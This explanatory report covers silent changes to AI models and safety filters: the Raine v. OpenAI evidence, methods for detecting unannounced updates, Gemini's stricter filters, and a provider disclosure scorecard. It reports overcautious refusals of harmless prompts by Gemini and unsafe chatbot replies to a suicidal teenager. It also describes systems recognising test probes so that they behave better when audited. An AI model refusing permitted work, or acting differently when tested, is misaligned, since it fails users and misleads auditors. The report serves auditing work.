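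Public code also goes out of date. In March 2023, X published its algorithm's code and Musk said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. X has since made only two major updates to that repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. If Musk's figure held, roughly 400 or more versions ran between those two updates. Bekavac and Mayer ask X to version its releases in step with the live system so that auditors can date their findings. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which their audit does not cover.

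### Raine v. OpenAI: the rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI deliberately loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm twice, to keep people using it. The complaint relies mainly on documents OpenAI published, including its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

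| Date | Published guidance |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; don't change or quit the conversation |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm comes under "Take extra care in risky situations" and is not on the list of disallowed content |

These documents are a much better record than anything xAI published about Grok in May 2025. Their text and dates are public, so OpenAI could hardly deny that the guidance changed, and the argument is mostly about what the changes meant. The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless isn't obviously asking for such content.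 The February 2025 version still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines reply that this instruction was hard to reconcile with the order to keep talking.

The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave, so a version dated 12 February doesn't show when the model Adam used started to follow it, or whether it ever did. To establish that, the court would need to know which GPT-4o snapshot, system prompt and classifiers handled his messages each day.

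The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits their allegation, but he might have used ChatGPT more as his condition worsened, regardless of the rules. Comparing how the old and new configurations respond to the same messages would be better evidence than the timing alone.

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that ChatGPT's other replies were safe, and the Raines quote several that were plainly unsafe.

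OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argued that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and said the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It did not discuss the changes to the Model Spec. The family's lawyer said OpenAI had ignored those changes, among other facts, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

### Raine v. OpenAI: the moderation scores

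The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His last photograph, which he took in preparation for his suicide, scored zero for self-harm risk.

The family describes this as tracking "in real-time". If OpenAI's systems logged the scores during the conversations, the company had recorded warnings for months. But OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier free to the public, and the parents had found the chats on Adam's devices. Their lawyers could have used the classifier to score every saved message after his death.

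The public record doesn't establish which of these happened. The lawyers don't explain in the complaint how they obtained the figures, and OpenAI doesn't mention them in its public statement. Some details hint that at least part of the analysis came later. The figure of 377 messages was public by the day after the family first sued (Fortune, 2025), so the lawyers had it before they could have obtained OpenAI's internal logs through the lawsuit. They attribute the photograph's score to "OpenAI's Moderation API", which is the name of the public service. They also write that a conversation-level analysis "would have revealed" warning signs, so they evidently had no log of one.

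None of this is conclusive. OpenAI could have given the family some data before the lawsuit, and the lawyers may have combined logged scores with their own. It is also hard to tell from the scores which system flagged the messages. Only 181 of the 377 scored above 50 percent, so the threshold was 50 percent or lower. The public classifier flags some categories at scores below 50 percent, but ChatGPT's internal system might do the same.

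A score logged on 4 April would be evidence that OpenAI's software detected the danger that day and that the company failed to act on it. A score computed in August would show only that OpenAI had a tool that could detect it. The August score could still support a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly, since the company could have used the tool, but it would be weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew. TIME reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them.

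A later score may also differ from the original. The internal classifier may be a different model from the public one, or use other thresholds. It may process the whole conversation, while the lawyers may have submitted messages one at a time. Context is especially important for the photograph. A score of zero from the live system would mean that the filter missed an emergency, but the same score from a later test of the picture alone might only reflect the lack of surrounding messages.

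OpenAI could clear this up by producing its logs, with the time of each score and the classifier's version. If the lawyers computed the scores, they could do so by producing their code and the full responses, which include the name of the model they requested. Sending Adam's messages to ChatGPT now would not help, because OpenAI has since changed its models and safeguards, for example by introducing a safety router months after his death.

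A court may not examine this evidence for some time. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and pause them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' case is one of the 12. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

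### What to log

Much of the published work on investigating AI incidents concerns agents, which can take actions such as sending email or running code. Its advice also applies to chatbots, since agents and chatbots both combine models with filters and other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs for every model, along with each model's complete inputs. In July 2025, Grok's complete input would have included the old instructions that were missing from the prompts on GitHub.

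The paper also recommends recording the inputs and outputs of the other components, such as filters. For the Raine case, that would mean storing each moderation score when the classifier produced it. For X, it would mean keeping the Grok label that led to each removal. These records also need version numbers and thresholds.

Some of the evidence disappears quickly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes a way to report security incidents involving agents, warns that manipulated text may exist only briefly, before or during the agent's work. It therefore recommends collecting message histories and execution logs, and keeping tamper-resistant records of changes to an agent's memory. ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default in Adam's account, and a copy of that memory from August 2025 would not necessarily show what ChatGPT had stored about him in February.

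Companies also have to decide how long to keep the logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* refers to a minimum of six months, which can be too short. The Raines sued on 26 August 2025. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had none from before 26 February, and the court could not have compared ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the rule change of 12 February. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one yet.

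Providers have good reasons not to keep complete logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that more detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and pose greater privacy risks. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores none of their data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* accepts that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggests restricting eligibility for such agreements. It also proposes that companies include redacted logs in their incident reports and give investigators fuller ones when an incident merits it.

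A company could reduce the privacy risk by deleting conversations sooner than the record of how its filters handled them. An entry with a time, a classifier version, a score and a threshold takes up little space and contains none of the user's words. The company would still have to restrict access to these records, since a list of self-harm flags on someone's account reveals a lot about them. And without the conversation, an investigator could tell that the filter had flagged a message, but not whether the flag was correct. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists the efficient collection, versioning and storage of these records among open research problems.

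## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

Outsiders don't have a provider's logs, but they can send the service the same messages at intervals and compare the results. The number of messages they need depends mostly on whether the service gives the same answer each time it receives the same message.

### How many probes are enough

Some filters give a text the same score until the provider changes something, as Perspective did. An auditor of such a filter can score a fixed set of test texts, or probes, every week. If even one score differs from one week to the next, something has changed.

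Suppose an update alters the scores of 1 percent of all texts. Each randomly chosen probe then has a 99 percent chance of keeping its old score. The chance that all 300 probes keep their scores is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so a set of 300 detects the update about 95 percent of the time. In general, if an update alters a share p of scores, n randomly chosen probes detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

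Retraining probably shifts almost every score a little, so a few probes would detect it. But a new rule about one slang term might affect only one text in a thousand, and 300 probes would miss it about three times in four. The auditor would need about 3,000 probes for a 95 percent chance of catching it. A service that shows only "blocked" or "allowed" is harder to test, because moving the threshold changes the result only for texts that score near it, so the auditor needs probes that score close to the threshold.

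Chatbots are harder still. Their answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to compare refusal rates. Suppose a chatbot refused 10 percent of a certain kind of prompt in March and refuses 13 percent in September. Auditors usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change (the power). The number of prompts needed on each date is roughly

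n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87] ÷ (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The expression in square brackets measures the random variation in the two refusal rates. The last term is the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

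| Refusal rate | Prompts needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 15% | about 680 |
| 10% to 13% | about 1,770 |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,700 |

An auditor using the 300 probes that worked well for the fixed scores would detect the rise from 10 to 13 percent only about one time in five.

The formula assumes a fresh random sample of prompts on each date. Reusing the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because many of them get the same treatment every time and cancel out of the comparison. If 4 percent of the prompts switch from answered to refused and 1 percent switch the other way, about 430 prompts are enough to detect the same three-point rise.

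### Classifiers that changed within a year

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, tested commercial services that recognise speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. They sent each of 12 datasets to three services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021, which gave 36 comparisons. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the comparisons, sometimes for the worse. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20 points.

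The data stayed the same, so the services must have changed. Overall accuracy can hide part of such a change. Amazon's sentiment classifier got better at recognising negative reviews and slightly worse at recognising positive ones. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset of results from 2020 to 2022, includes a Microsoft service that changed 3 percent of its predictions while its accuracy hardly moved. A safety filter could likewise start blocking one group's harmless posts and stop blocking another's with no change in its overall error rate, so an auditor should compare its verdicts on individual messages.

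Measuring a change precisely takes more data than noticing one. Chen and colleagues needed 15,000 to 21,000 randomly chosen examples to estimate, to within about 1 percent, how often each service confused one category with another. They reduced this to between 1,100 and 10,300 by grouping the examples and sampling more from the groups where the service's answers varied most. This method needs examples with known correct labels, which are expensive to produce for borderline abuse or self-harm.

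### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes in a chatbot, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these snapshots as separate versions, so the results show how much a model can differ between versions but are not evidence that OpenAI silently changed one.

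On 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, GPT-4 answered 21 percent in March and 5 percent in June. That drop is unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 questions, but GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 percent could be. When the questions came with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78 to 31 percent. The study suggested that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but a change in the model's training could have had the same effect.

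More audits should run each snapshot twice, as the study did, to find out how much of a difference is random. GPT-3.5 answered 27 percent of opinion-survey questions differently in June than in March. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8 percent of questions and the two June runs on 7 percent, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

Another result was easy to misread as a loss of ability. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June because the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that the testing site couldn't run. With the extra text removed, the share of correct answers rose from 52 to 70 percent over the same period.

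The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that the original mathematics test asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100 percent. They found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite", and that the decline disappeared when they tested composite numbers, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023).

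A revised version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the score still fell from 84 to 51 percent. Much of the drop came from the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the scores were 60 and 51 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, only of different behaviour on certain prompts, and that slightly different prompts could bring the capability back.

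They were mostly right, but behaviour is what matters for a safety filter. A user who gets a refusal isn't helped by the fact that another wording would have worked. Auditors still have to watch for changes in format. In March, GPT-4 often explained its refusals in a paragraph, and by June it gave a single short apology. The researchers labelled every reply by hand, but a script that recognised refusals by their March wording might have counted some of the June ones as answers.

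Testing on two dates also reveals little about when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed this by asking ChatGPT the same questions every day or every month. But frequent testing with ordinary benchmarks is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing all the answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full text of a model's answers, most of which is ignored when counting only refusals or correct answers. If a model hasn't changed, an old answer and a new answer to the same prompt should resemble each other about as much as two old answers do. The test measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers together to see how large a difference arises by chance.

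In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's model about as much as GPT-3.5 did. All of the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed, although the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.

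Meta's public weights provided a baseline for comparison. An auditor of a closed service has to save enough answers in advance, because nobody outside the company can produce more from the old version later.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how the test performs when a provider uses a different model for only some requests. When 20 percent of the answers came from a quantized version, the test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. They also found that differences in serving software can cause false alarms even when the provider is honest. Simpler methods did worse. Trained text classifiers couldn't distinguish quantized models from the originals, and asking a model to identify itself rarely produced reliable details.

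General tests are poorly suited to detecting changes in safety filters, because a filter probably affects far fewer than 20 percent of ordinary messages. If an auditor compares answers about Wikipedia articles, a stricter self-harm filter will almost certainly go undetected. The probes have to include messages that the filter might act on.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did include such messages. It tested resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and applied Gao and colleagues' method to answers to two collections of harmful requests and to mathematics and science questions. It warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test and doesn't certify that the reseller is serving the right model. The same limit applies to tests of filters. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute, which would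 be useful for measuring a safety router.

### Monitoring every hour for a few cents

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to notice changes. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these logarithms. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests.

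The researchers tested the method on models they had slightly altered. The table gives its AUC, which is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen changed model as more different than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
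| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect even a single step of additional training. The researchers then ran it hourly on 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. The researchers also asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

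The number of false alarms is unknown without the providers' confirmation, but the researchers required the difference to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This kind of monitoring needs a strict threshold because, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each hourly test, 189 endpoints would have produced about 227 false alarms a day.

The method found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is good evidence that the underlying models were stable but weak evidence about the filters, because the prompt, the letter "x", gives a safety classifier nothing to flag. The method also needs log probabilities, which many APIs don't report. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them.

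*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes that needs only the text a model returns. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it always writes the same one. The researchers find these prompts by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer.

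To check for a change, they then send five such prompts three times each. This achieved an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

One prompt wouldn't be reliable enough, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens will write the same one three times in a row in a quarter of cases, which would look like a broken tie. Using five prompts reduces this problem. In a live trial, the researchers tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Two more may have been similar redirects, and the other five remain unexplained.

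Some providers' APIs don't allow this test as designed. For example, users can't set the temperature to zero on Anthropic's newest models. Hidden reasoning can also prevent a tester from seeing the first token. Neither the letter "x" nor a random short prompt is likely to trigger a safety filter.

### A changed filter or changed messages

A company that uses someone else's filter may see the first sign of a filter change in its own traffic. For example, a forum's filter might block 2 percent of comments one month and 4 percent the next. The provider may have made the filter stricter, or the forum's users may have started arguing about an election.

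*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how easily a change in incoming messages can set off an alarm. Leong kept four safety classifiers fixed and changed the texts they received, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so none of the alarms came from a provider changing its classifier. A monitor that compared recent scores with earlier ones raised a valid alarm in 87 percent of runs, after about 40 messages on average when it used the latest 100 scores. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

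The forum can check whether its filter or its users changed by rescoring 300 old comments as fixed probes. If the scores are the same as before, the users have probably changed. If the scores differ, the filter has changed, although the users may have changed as well. The forum should keep the original probes even when their slang goes out of date, and add newer comments as a separate set.

### Which part changed, and whether the provider is watching

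None of these methods directly identifies which component changed. Chauvin and colleagues note that log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software. But an auditor can narrow the possibilities by combining tests. Suppose a chatbot begins refusing more borderline questions while its log probabilities for harmless prompts stay the same. A change to the model's weights or system prompt would normally shift those log probabilities too, so the change was more likely in a separate classifier or safety router. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the provider had retrained the classifier or lowered its threshold.

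Providers can also recognise probes. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could match incoming prompts against known benchmarks and send those requests to the advertised model and all others to a cheaper one. A safety filter could likewise be stricter on published test questions than on similar messages from ordinary users. This can happen unintentionally if a provider's staff add a published set of harmful prompts to a classifier's training data, because the classifier will then do better on those prompts than on new ones.

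Auditors can protect themselves by keeping some probes secret and rewording others. Where the provider's terms allow it, they should also use several accounts, in case earlier flags lead to stricter treatment, as they could in Codex.

Cai and colleagues consider special hardware the strongest protection. Some chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce a signed statement of which software and weights are inside. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced tokens processed per second by only 3 percent. But the provider has to agree to use the hardware, and the statement would cover a safety filter only if the provider ran the filter inside the sealed area too.

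### The complaints about Gemini in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, many people complained that Google had made the filters in its Gemini chatbot stricter. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) attributes the problem to an app update released around 26 August. Users reported blocked fiction and role-play, and one said Gemini had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown (a simple text format) as a security risk. According to the article, the release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", and the app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

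The complaints are good evidence that some people got annoying refusals, but much weaker evidence that the August update caused them. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026) reported on 6 August, almost three weeks before the update, that users suspected tighter safety systems. Google can also change filters on its own servers without updating the app, so the app's version number may be unrelated to the filter.

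The forum post *Urgent Feedback* makes much the same criticism of an earlier Gemini version. Techzine also described an earlier case, in which an app for people with PTSD became unusable because Gemini classified their experiences as too explicit. Developers in that case also reported that Google had replaced a model version without notice.

Ratings can't isolate the cause either. Gemini's rating on Apple devices fell from 3.66 to 2.87 after a June update, according to MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026). Users blamed false answers, missing image-editing tools and a layout bug. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) later reported a poll with more than 1,200 votes in which over 60 percent said Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters were self-selected readers, and the question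 covered the whole product, not just its filters.

The most detailed evidence is a set of 26 tests that one user posted on Google's developer forum. The user argued that Gemini blocked harmless creative writing but missed explicit images. However, an article that The AI Downside published on 8 September dates the post to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another. If the August date is right, the tests came before the update that supposedly caused the problem. Even with a reliable date, the tests can show that the filter makes mistakes but not that it has become stricter, because there are no earlier results to compare them with.

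The complaints suggest what to test. An auditor could have sent Gemini the same set of harmless fiction prompts and technical questions, including the one about Markdown, every week. If refusals had risen from 1 to 5 percent, about 280 prompts on each date would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Someone could start now and detect the next change. But without saved results from July, outsiders cannot measure how much the filter changed in August unless Google supplies the old version.

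## The Silent Updates Scorecard: what nine providers and seven hosts disclose

Outsiders would need less of this detective work if providers published a dated record of every change. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how close companies come to doing so. They scored nine providers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models from several developers: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

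### The questions and the scores

The Scorecard's 29 questions for providers fall into seven groups: version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, safety evaluations, settings that help people reproduce results, and outside monitoring. The table shows the results most relevant to silent updates.

| Group | Question | Providers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Do model names include a version or date? | 9 of 9 |
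| Versioning | Does the documentation explain how to pin an exact version? | 5 of 9 |
| Versioning | Does the provider list the snapshot behind each alias? | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog | Is there a public changelog? | 8 of 9 |
| Changelog | Does it describe changes in behaviour, not just new models? | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Changelog | Does it flag safety-relevant changes? | 2 of 9 |
| Chatbot and API | Does the provider disclose which snapshot its chatbot runs? | 0 of 7 |
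| Safety evaluations | Does the provider publish numerical results? | 7 of 9 |
| Safety evaluations | Does it name the exact version it evaluated? | 1 of 9 |
| Safety evaluations | Can an outsider link an API response to its evaluation? | 0 of 9 |
| Safety evaluations | Does the content policy apply to a specific model version? | 0 of 9 |
| Monitoring | Do the terms of service permit benchmarking? | 3 of 9 |

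Abraham and Bucknall used only public evidence: documentation, terms of service, ordinary API responses and archived web pages from up to a year earlier. They fixed the scoring rules in advance. One person scored every company and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a URL, an access date and a quoted passage. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

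The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each got 15, AI21 got 12 and Meta got 8. Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot, so they could earn at most 35 points. As a percentage, Cohere's score is slightly higher than OpenAI's.

The totals are less informative than the individual answers. Most questions are worth one point, but those that ask for a number of days, such as the notice before retirement, are worth up to three. The six questions about retirement are therefore worth up to 12 points, and the seven about safety evaluations only 7. A company could gain more points by retiring its models slowly than by linking its safety tests to the models people use.

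Only two providers flag safety-relevant changes in their notes, such as a change in refusals or in a safety classifier. Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs cover launches and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. But they did not ask whether safety filters have their own versions, so a provider could get full marks and still change its classifiers without identifying them.

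For the question about chatbots, a family name such as "GPT-5" doesn't count, because it may cover several snapshots. An alias such as "chat-latest" doesn't count either. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes it as the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses. A developer can use this alias to test roughly what ChatGPT's users get, but without ChatGPT's own system prompt and filters.

### The hosts

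The hosts answered four separate questions about the model version they serve, technical details such as quantization, fixed identifiers for deployments, and records of past deployments. Six of the seven scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two.

Hosts with these nearly identical scores differ greatly. Only Together AI discloses how it quantizes each model, so the other hosts with three points must have met every other criterion, including the one about fixed identifiers. Replicate and Groq are both in this group, but Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, while Groq automatically moves requests for some old model names to newer models. An auditor can therefore rely on a name much more at Replicate than at Groq.

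None of the four questions specifically covers safety filters, although these can also differ between hosts. Azure applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not apply the same filtering, so the same version of GPT-5 may answer a question on one service and not on the other.

### Where the chain of custody breaks

Abraham and Bucknall also tried to connect each provider's most recent safety document to the model on sale. They checked whether the provider had named the exact version it tested, whether developers could still request that version, and whether the description was detailed enough for someone to repeat the tests. They found that none of the nine providers met all three conditions.

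The companies do run safety tests. Six of them repeat their evaluations after major releases, and six publish comparisons between versions. But they usually don't state precisely which system produced the numbers.

Anthropic came closest. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers to one fixed snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model that customers use.

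Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic credit for naming the snapshot but not for letting outsiders link an API response to its evaluation. They reasoned that the model name in a response is only the provider's claim. A customer can't check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match the ones Anthropic tested.

The zero on this question depends on how strictly one reads it. In the scoring notes, a provider passes if an outsider can use public information to connect a model in the API to a published evaluation, which Anthropic arguably allows for Opus 4.7. In the main analysis, the outsider must also be able to verify that the deployed and evaluated systems are identical, which would probably require something like the signed hardware statements that Cai and colleagues tested. Both standards are useful, but the zero shows only that no provider lets outsiders verify the match, not that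 every provider fails to disclose it.

The zero for content policies also needs interpretation, because a usage policy mainly tells customers what they may do, and a company can reasonably apply one policy to its whole service. But an investigator more often needs to know which rules a particular model was following, as in the Raine case. A provider could record this by listing the relevant guidance and filter versions for each snapshot, without writing a new usage policy each time.

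### From the GPT-5 system card to the API

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study, but an auditor would still struggle to check its published scores. In one test in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used known jailbreaks to request help with non-violent crime. The model gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5 percent of the time, and gpt-5-main 93.4 percent.

An auditor who wants to repeat this test must first find the models. OpenAI created both names as labels for the system card. It states there that the API gives access to the thinking model, and the API has a snapshot with the same date as the card, gpt-5-2025-08-07. That snapshot is probably the thinking model, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot it evaluated.

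The other model is harder to find. OpenAI's instructions for developers, quoted in the forum thread *GPT-5 vs GPT-5 Chat, what's the difference?*, give "gpt-5-chat-latest" as the API name for ChatGPT's non-reasoning model. The blogger Nils Durner guessed that this was gpt-5-main and noticed that it had no version, unlike the other GPT-5 models in the API. At the time, the name pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page now describes the snapshot as "previously used in ChatGPT".

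On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares this version, "gpt-5-oct-3", with an earlier one, "gpt-5-aug-15". The earlier label suggests that OpenAI had already changed the model eight days after publishing the original card.

The addendum gives results for two dated versions on the same tests, which makes it one of the better disclosures from any provider. The share of acceptable answers rose from 78.5 to 91.0 percent on conversations about sexual exploitation and fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent on extremism. If gpt-5-chat-latest followed these updates, an auditor who used it in September and again in late October would have tested two different models under the same name.

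Even an auditor with the right snapshot couldn't reproduce some of the tests in the original card. OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities at a higher verbosity (a setting that controls how much the model writes) than the API allows, and warns that this can affect the results. It tested a "near-final version" of gpt-5-thinking for deception in realistic conversations. Microsoft's testers used several checkpoints (versions saved during development).

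The scores for older models can also change. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest versions of models such as o3, and notes that their results may differ from those it published at launch. If two system cards give different scores for o3, the scores may therefore come from different versions of the model.

### Ten models called deepseek-chat

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under the unversioned API name "deepseek-chat" between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2.

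One of them, V3.1-Terminus, lasted a week. An audit that ran from 20 September to 1 October 2025 would have tested three: V3.1 at first, V3.1-Terminus from 22 September and V3.2-Exp from 29 September. If the auditor had sent the harmless questions in the first week and the harmful ones in the second, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the question type with the effect of the model changes.

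These weren't silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's own definition, because DeepSeek published a date and a name for each release. A researcher who saved the date of every request could work out which model had answered, except perhaps on the day of a switch. But the alias didn't let the researcher request an earlier release, so repeating the test would have meant finding another host that still ran that release.

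The entries also cover ability in much more detail than safety. They report better scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions. In June 2024, DeepSeek wrote that the model had become significantly better at playing characters, a change that might also have affected how it handled harmful role-play. None of the ten entries reports how often the new model refuses requests.

DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue deepseek-chat on 24 July 2026, but it has also changed the model behind a newer name, deepseek-v4-flash, which looks like a specific version. The name pointed to a preview model in April and a retrained one from 31 July. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired the retrained model and temporarily sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash.

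### Terms that may restrict testing

When a provider discloses little, outsiders can try to test its models, but its terms of service may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found possible restrictions at six of the nine providers. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a company could try to apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

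This does not mean that six providers ban independent audits. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, and a university researcher who publishes refusal rates isn't obviously building a competing product. In the study's main example of enforcement, Anthropic cut off a rival, OpenAI, from Claude in July 2025, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall document no case of a provider using such a clause against an academic auditor.

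Still, vague terms can discourage auditors even if no company enforces them. The methods for detecting silent updates depend on sending the same probes for months or years. If the provider suspends the account halfway through, the auditor can't make the next comparison. A cautious university might not approve the project. Good documentation and openness to testing also don't always go together. Cohere, for example, had one of the two best scores but the most explicit restriction. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing.

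### How reliable the scores are

The largest weakness is that only one person did the scoring. The paper gives the number of providers that document behaviour changes as "four" in the text but three in the accompanying count, an error that a second scorer might have caught. Either way, most providers don't document these changes, and anyone can check the published evidence. But small scoring differences matter for the ranking, where one point separates OpenAI from Cohere.

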